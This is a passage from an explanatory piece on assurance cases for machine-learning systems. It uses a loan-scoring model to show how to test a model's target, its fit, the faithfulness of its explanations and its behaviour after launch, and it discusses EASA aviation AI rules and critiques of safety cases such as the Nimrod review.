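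These rules are still proposals. EASA published the first set, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA issued a draft technical paper that extends its work to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

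Engineers can check some aviation models against the data the models are meant to reproduce. Werner and colleagues discuss ACAS X, which looks up precalculated data to advise pilots how to avoid a collision. The data take up too much memory for current certified equipment, so engineers use neural networks to compress them. Compression by networks alone introduces errors, but engineers can find these errors by comparing the networks' outputs with the original data. A lender can't check its model this way because it has no table showing who would repay.

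### Five claims about the loan model

The lender's case for its model could rest on five claims. For each one, the table gives a test and a result that would defeat the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeating result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Default" is the right target | Staff read 200 files labelled "defaulted" | Many of the borrowers repaid in full | Repair the labels and retrain, or do not deploy |
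| The model fits the people it will score | Predicted and actual defaults at each branch, including some people it would refuse | Predictions are clearly wrong for a group | Repair the model; officers decide for that group meanwhile |
| The explanation is faithful to the model | The lender reruns the model with the changes named in its letters | A named change would not alter the decision | Repair the letters, or use a readable model |
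| Equally good models give similar reasons | Ten retrained models score the same applicants | The models disagree about the decision or main reason | An officer decides |
| Readers can act on the explanation | Applicants choose what to change; officers review files with planted errors | Applicants choose changes that won't work, or officers miss most errors | Rewrite the letters or change the review; do not deploy if safety depends on it |

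Before it runs the tests, the lender should write down which results would defeat its argument, with a numerical threshold for each. Otherwise it will be tempted to call whatever result it gets good enough.

The first issue is the target. Suppose the lender labels a loan "defaulted" when the borrower falls 90 days behind. Staff read the files for 200 of these loans and find that 50 of the borrowers later repaid everything with interest. The model has learned to predict lateness as well as loss. If the lender has the final payment dates, it can correct the labels, but it must then repeat all its other tests, because those tests used a model trained on the old labels. Without the dates, it has no sound basis for using the model to predict losses.

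Fit is harder to test for people the lender refuses, because the lender never sees whether they would have repaid. It could approve a random 200 of the applicants it would normally refuse, all with a predicted risk of about 25%, and wait. If the prediction is right, 150 will repay and 50 will default. A default costs this lender as much as four repaid loans earn, so the test would cost it the profit from 50 repaid loans. If only 30 default, the lender gains that same amount and learns that it has been refusing people it should have approved. The number of defaults typically varies by about six by chance, so a result of 30 would be strong evidence against the model. The lender should keep these loans small, since a default also harms the borrower.

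Software can check faithfulness by rerunning the model for every letter before it goes out. Staff should also read a sample, because the wording of a letter may be wrong even when the calculation is right. If they find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen letters, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its letters are wrong. With 2,000 refusals a year, up to about 20 letters could still be wrong.

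To compare reasons, the lender retrains the model ten times on different samples of its records and discards any version that is clearly less accurate. It might require in advance that at least eight of the ten refuse an applicant for the same main reason. Suppose the live model refuses an applicant mainly because of late payments, but six of the retrained versions have debt ratio as the main reason. A letter that names late payments still describes the live model correctly, and the law may require it. But the lender has weak grounds for telling her that late payments are the main reason she is a risk, so an officer should look at her file.

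To test the last claim, which concerns people, the lender can show applicants sample letters, ask which of several changes would have led to approval, and check their answers against the model. It can also test whether officers catch planted errors, as the previous section described. If officers miss most of the errors, the lender must remove "an officer will catch mistakes" from its argument. The case would then depend on the model itself making few enough mistakes.

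A lender should also not assume that moderate confidence in each claim gives it the same confidence in all of them together. If it is 90% sure of each of the five claims and its doubts about them are unrelated, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵ = 0.59). If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

### Fit before reasons about a person

The lender must establish whether its model fits before it treats an explanation as a reason about a person, as an example with its original formula shows. An applicant with a high debt ratio, two late payments and older accounts has a sum of −1.1 (−3.0 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) and a predicted risk of 25%, so the lender refuses her.

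Suppose the lender now buys payment records from a credit agency for borrowers at the eleven branches that kept poor records. It finds 400 past borrowers with the same features as this applicant. The model predicts that 100 of them defaulted, but only 60 did. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9, so the model's estimate of their risk is almost certainly too high. At these branches, each late payment should have added about 0.18 to the sum instead of 0.5. That puts the applicant's risk at 15%, so the lender should have approved her.

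Her letter reads, "We refused you because of two late payments. Without them, we would have approved you." This explanation is faithful to the model, since her predicted risk without the late payments is 11%. Ten models trained on the same archive would probably produce the same reason. The applicant understands the letter and knows what to do. The last three claims in the table therefore hold, but the letter falsely implies that two late payments make her too risky. Further tests of the explanation would not reveal the mistake, because none of them compares the model's predictions with outcomes at the other branches.

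Checking model fit first is necessary only when someone uses the explanation to draw conclusions about the applicant. A developer looking for faults can explain a model before knowing whether it fits. If the lender has already used the faulty model to refuse people, it still owes them a true account of what the model did, and it should also correct the decisions.

### After launch

An assurance case describes a model at one point in time, but both the model and its applicants can change. If banks across the country cut credit limits, many people's debt ratios will rise even though they owe no more than before. The lender's formula would then give them higher risk estimates, and its weight on debt ratio might no longer be right.

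The lender can notice a change in applicants within weeks by comparing new applications with the training data. A change in how features relate to defaults takes longer to detect. Suppose the lender makes 500 loans a month and expects 10% to default, but the true rate rises to 12%. One month's loans will contain about 60 defaults instead of 50, and chance often produces such a difference. Six months' loans will contain about 360 instead of 300, which chance would very rarely produce. But borrowers may take a year or two to default, so the lender should also watch for early signs, such as missed first payments.

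Other properties of a model can deteriorate besides its accuracy. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) lists "control of dynamics", its term for managing change, separately under fairness, transparency and reliability. A lender needs this separation because retraining can make a model more accurate while making its explanations false.

Suppose the lender retrains its model to correct the weight on late payments. Each late payment now adds 0.2 and a high debt ratio adds 1.3, while the other numbers stay the same. The software that writes the letters still uses the old formula. An applicant with a high debt ratio, two late payments and young accounts now has a predicted risk of 29%. Her letter, based on the old weights, says that she would have got the loan without the late payments. Under the new model, her risk without them would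 still have been 21%, just above the threshold. A lower debt ratio would have reduced it to 10%, but the letter lists late payments first.

The lender can prevent this by storing the model version, inputs, threshold and explanation together for every decision, and by not deploying a new model until the letters pass their tests again. Advice also needs an expiry date, because an applicant might spend six months paying down her debt in response to a letter and then find that the lender has changed the model. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, or at least tell her that the rules may change.

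Systems built on language models can change without the lender retraining anything, such as when the supplier updates the model or an employee edits the prompt. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, according to the OCC's November framework, validating such systems only once may not be enough. A lender that can't control updates should regularly rerun the same set of old applications and stop automatic decisions if the answers change by more than a predetermined amount.

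### Cases written to confirm a decision

Critics of assurance cases say that organisations often write them after deciding to use a system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had failed to identify the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser was involved but did not prevent the failure.

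Defenders reply that a written argument gives outsiders something definite to criticise. Porter and colleagues warn against filling in their template mechanically, and they want the people a system affects to help write and check each case. Stating in advance which results would defeat the argument also helps, because a lender that has promised to stop if 24% of a supposedly safe group defaults can't easily redefine success later. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the organisation being willing to accept that its argument has failed.

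The evidence that outsiders find faults is stronger than the evidence that assurance cases prevent them. University of Michigan researchers, for example, used their own patient data to show that Epic's first sepsis model performed worse than the company had reported. They could hardly have measured the difference from Epic's documents alone.

An audit can also be superficial. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits and publish summaries of the results. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported on the city's enforcement of this law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The difference shows how much the result of a check can depend on who carries it out, although the cases concerned duties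 under the law and aren't evidence that the hiring tools were biased.

For the loan model, an independent auditor would therefore need the held-out records, the ability to query the live model and permission to collect outcomes from elsewhere. The lender can reasonably ask her to protect customers' data and trade secrets, but it should not be able to choose which findings she publishes. She must be free to report that the model does not fit the people it scores, and someone with the authority to switch the model off must receive that report.
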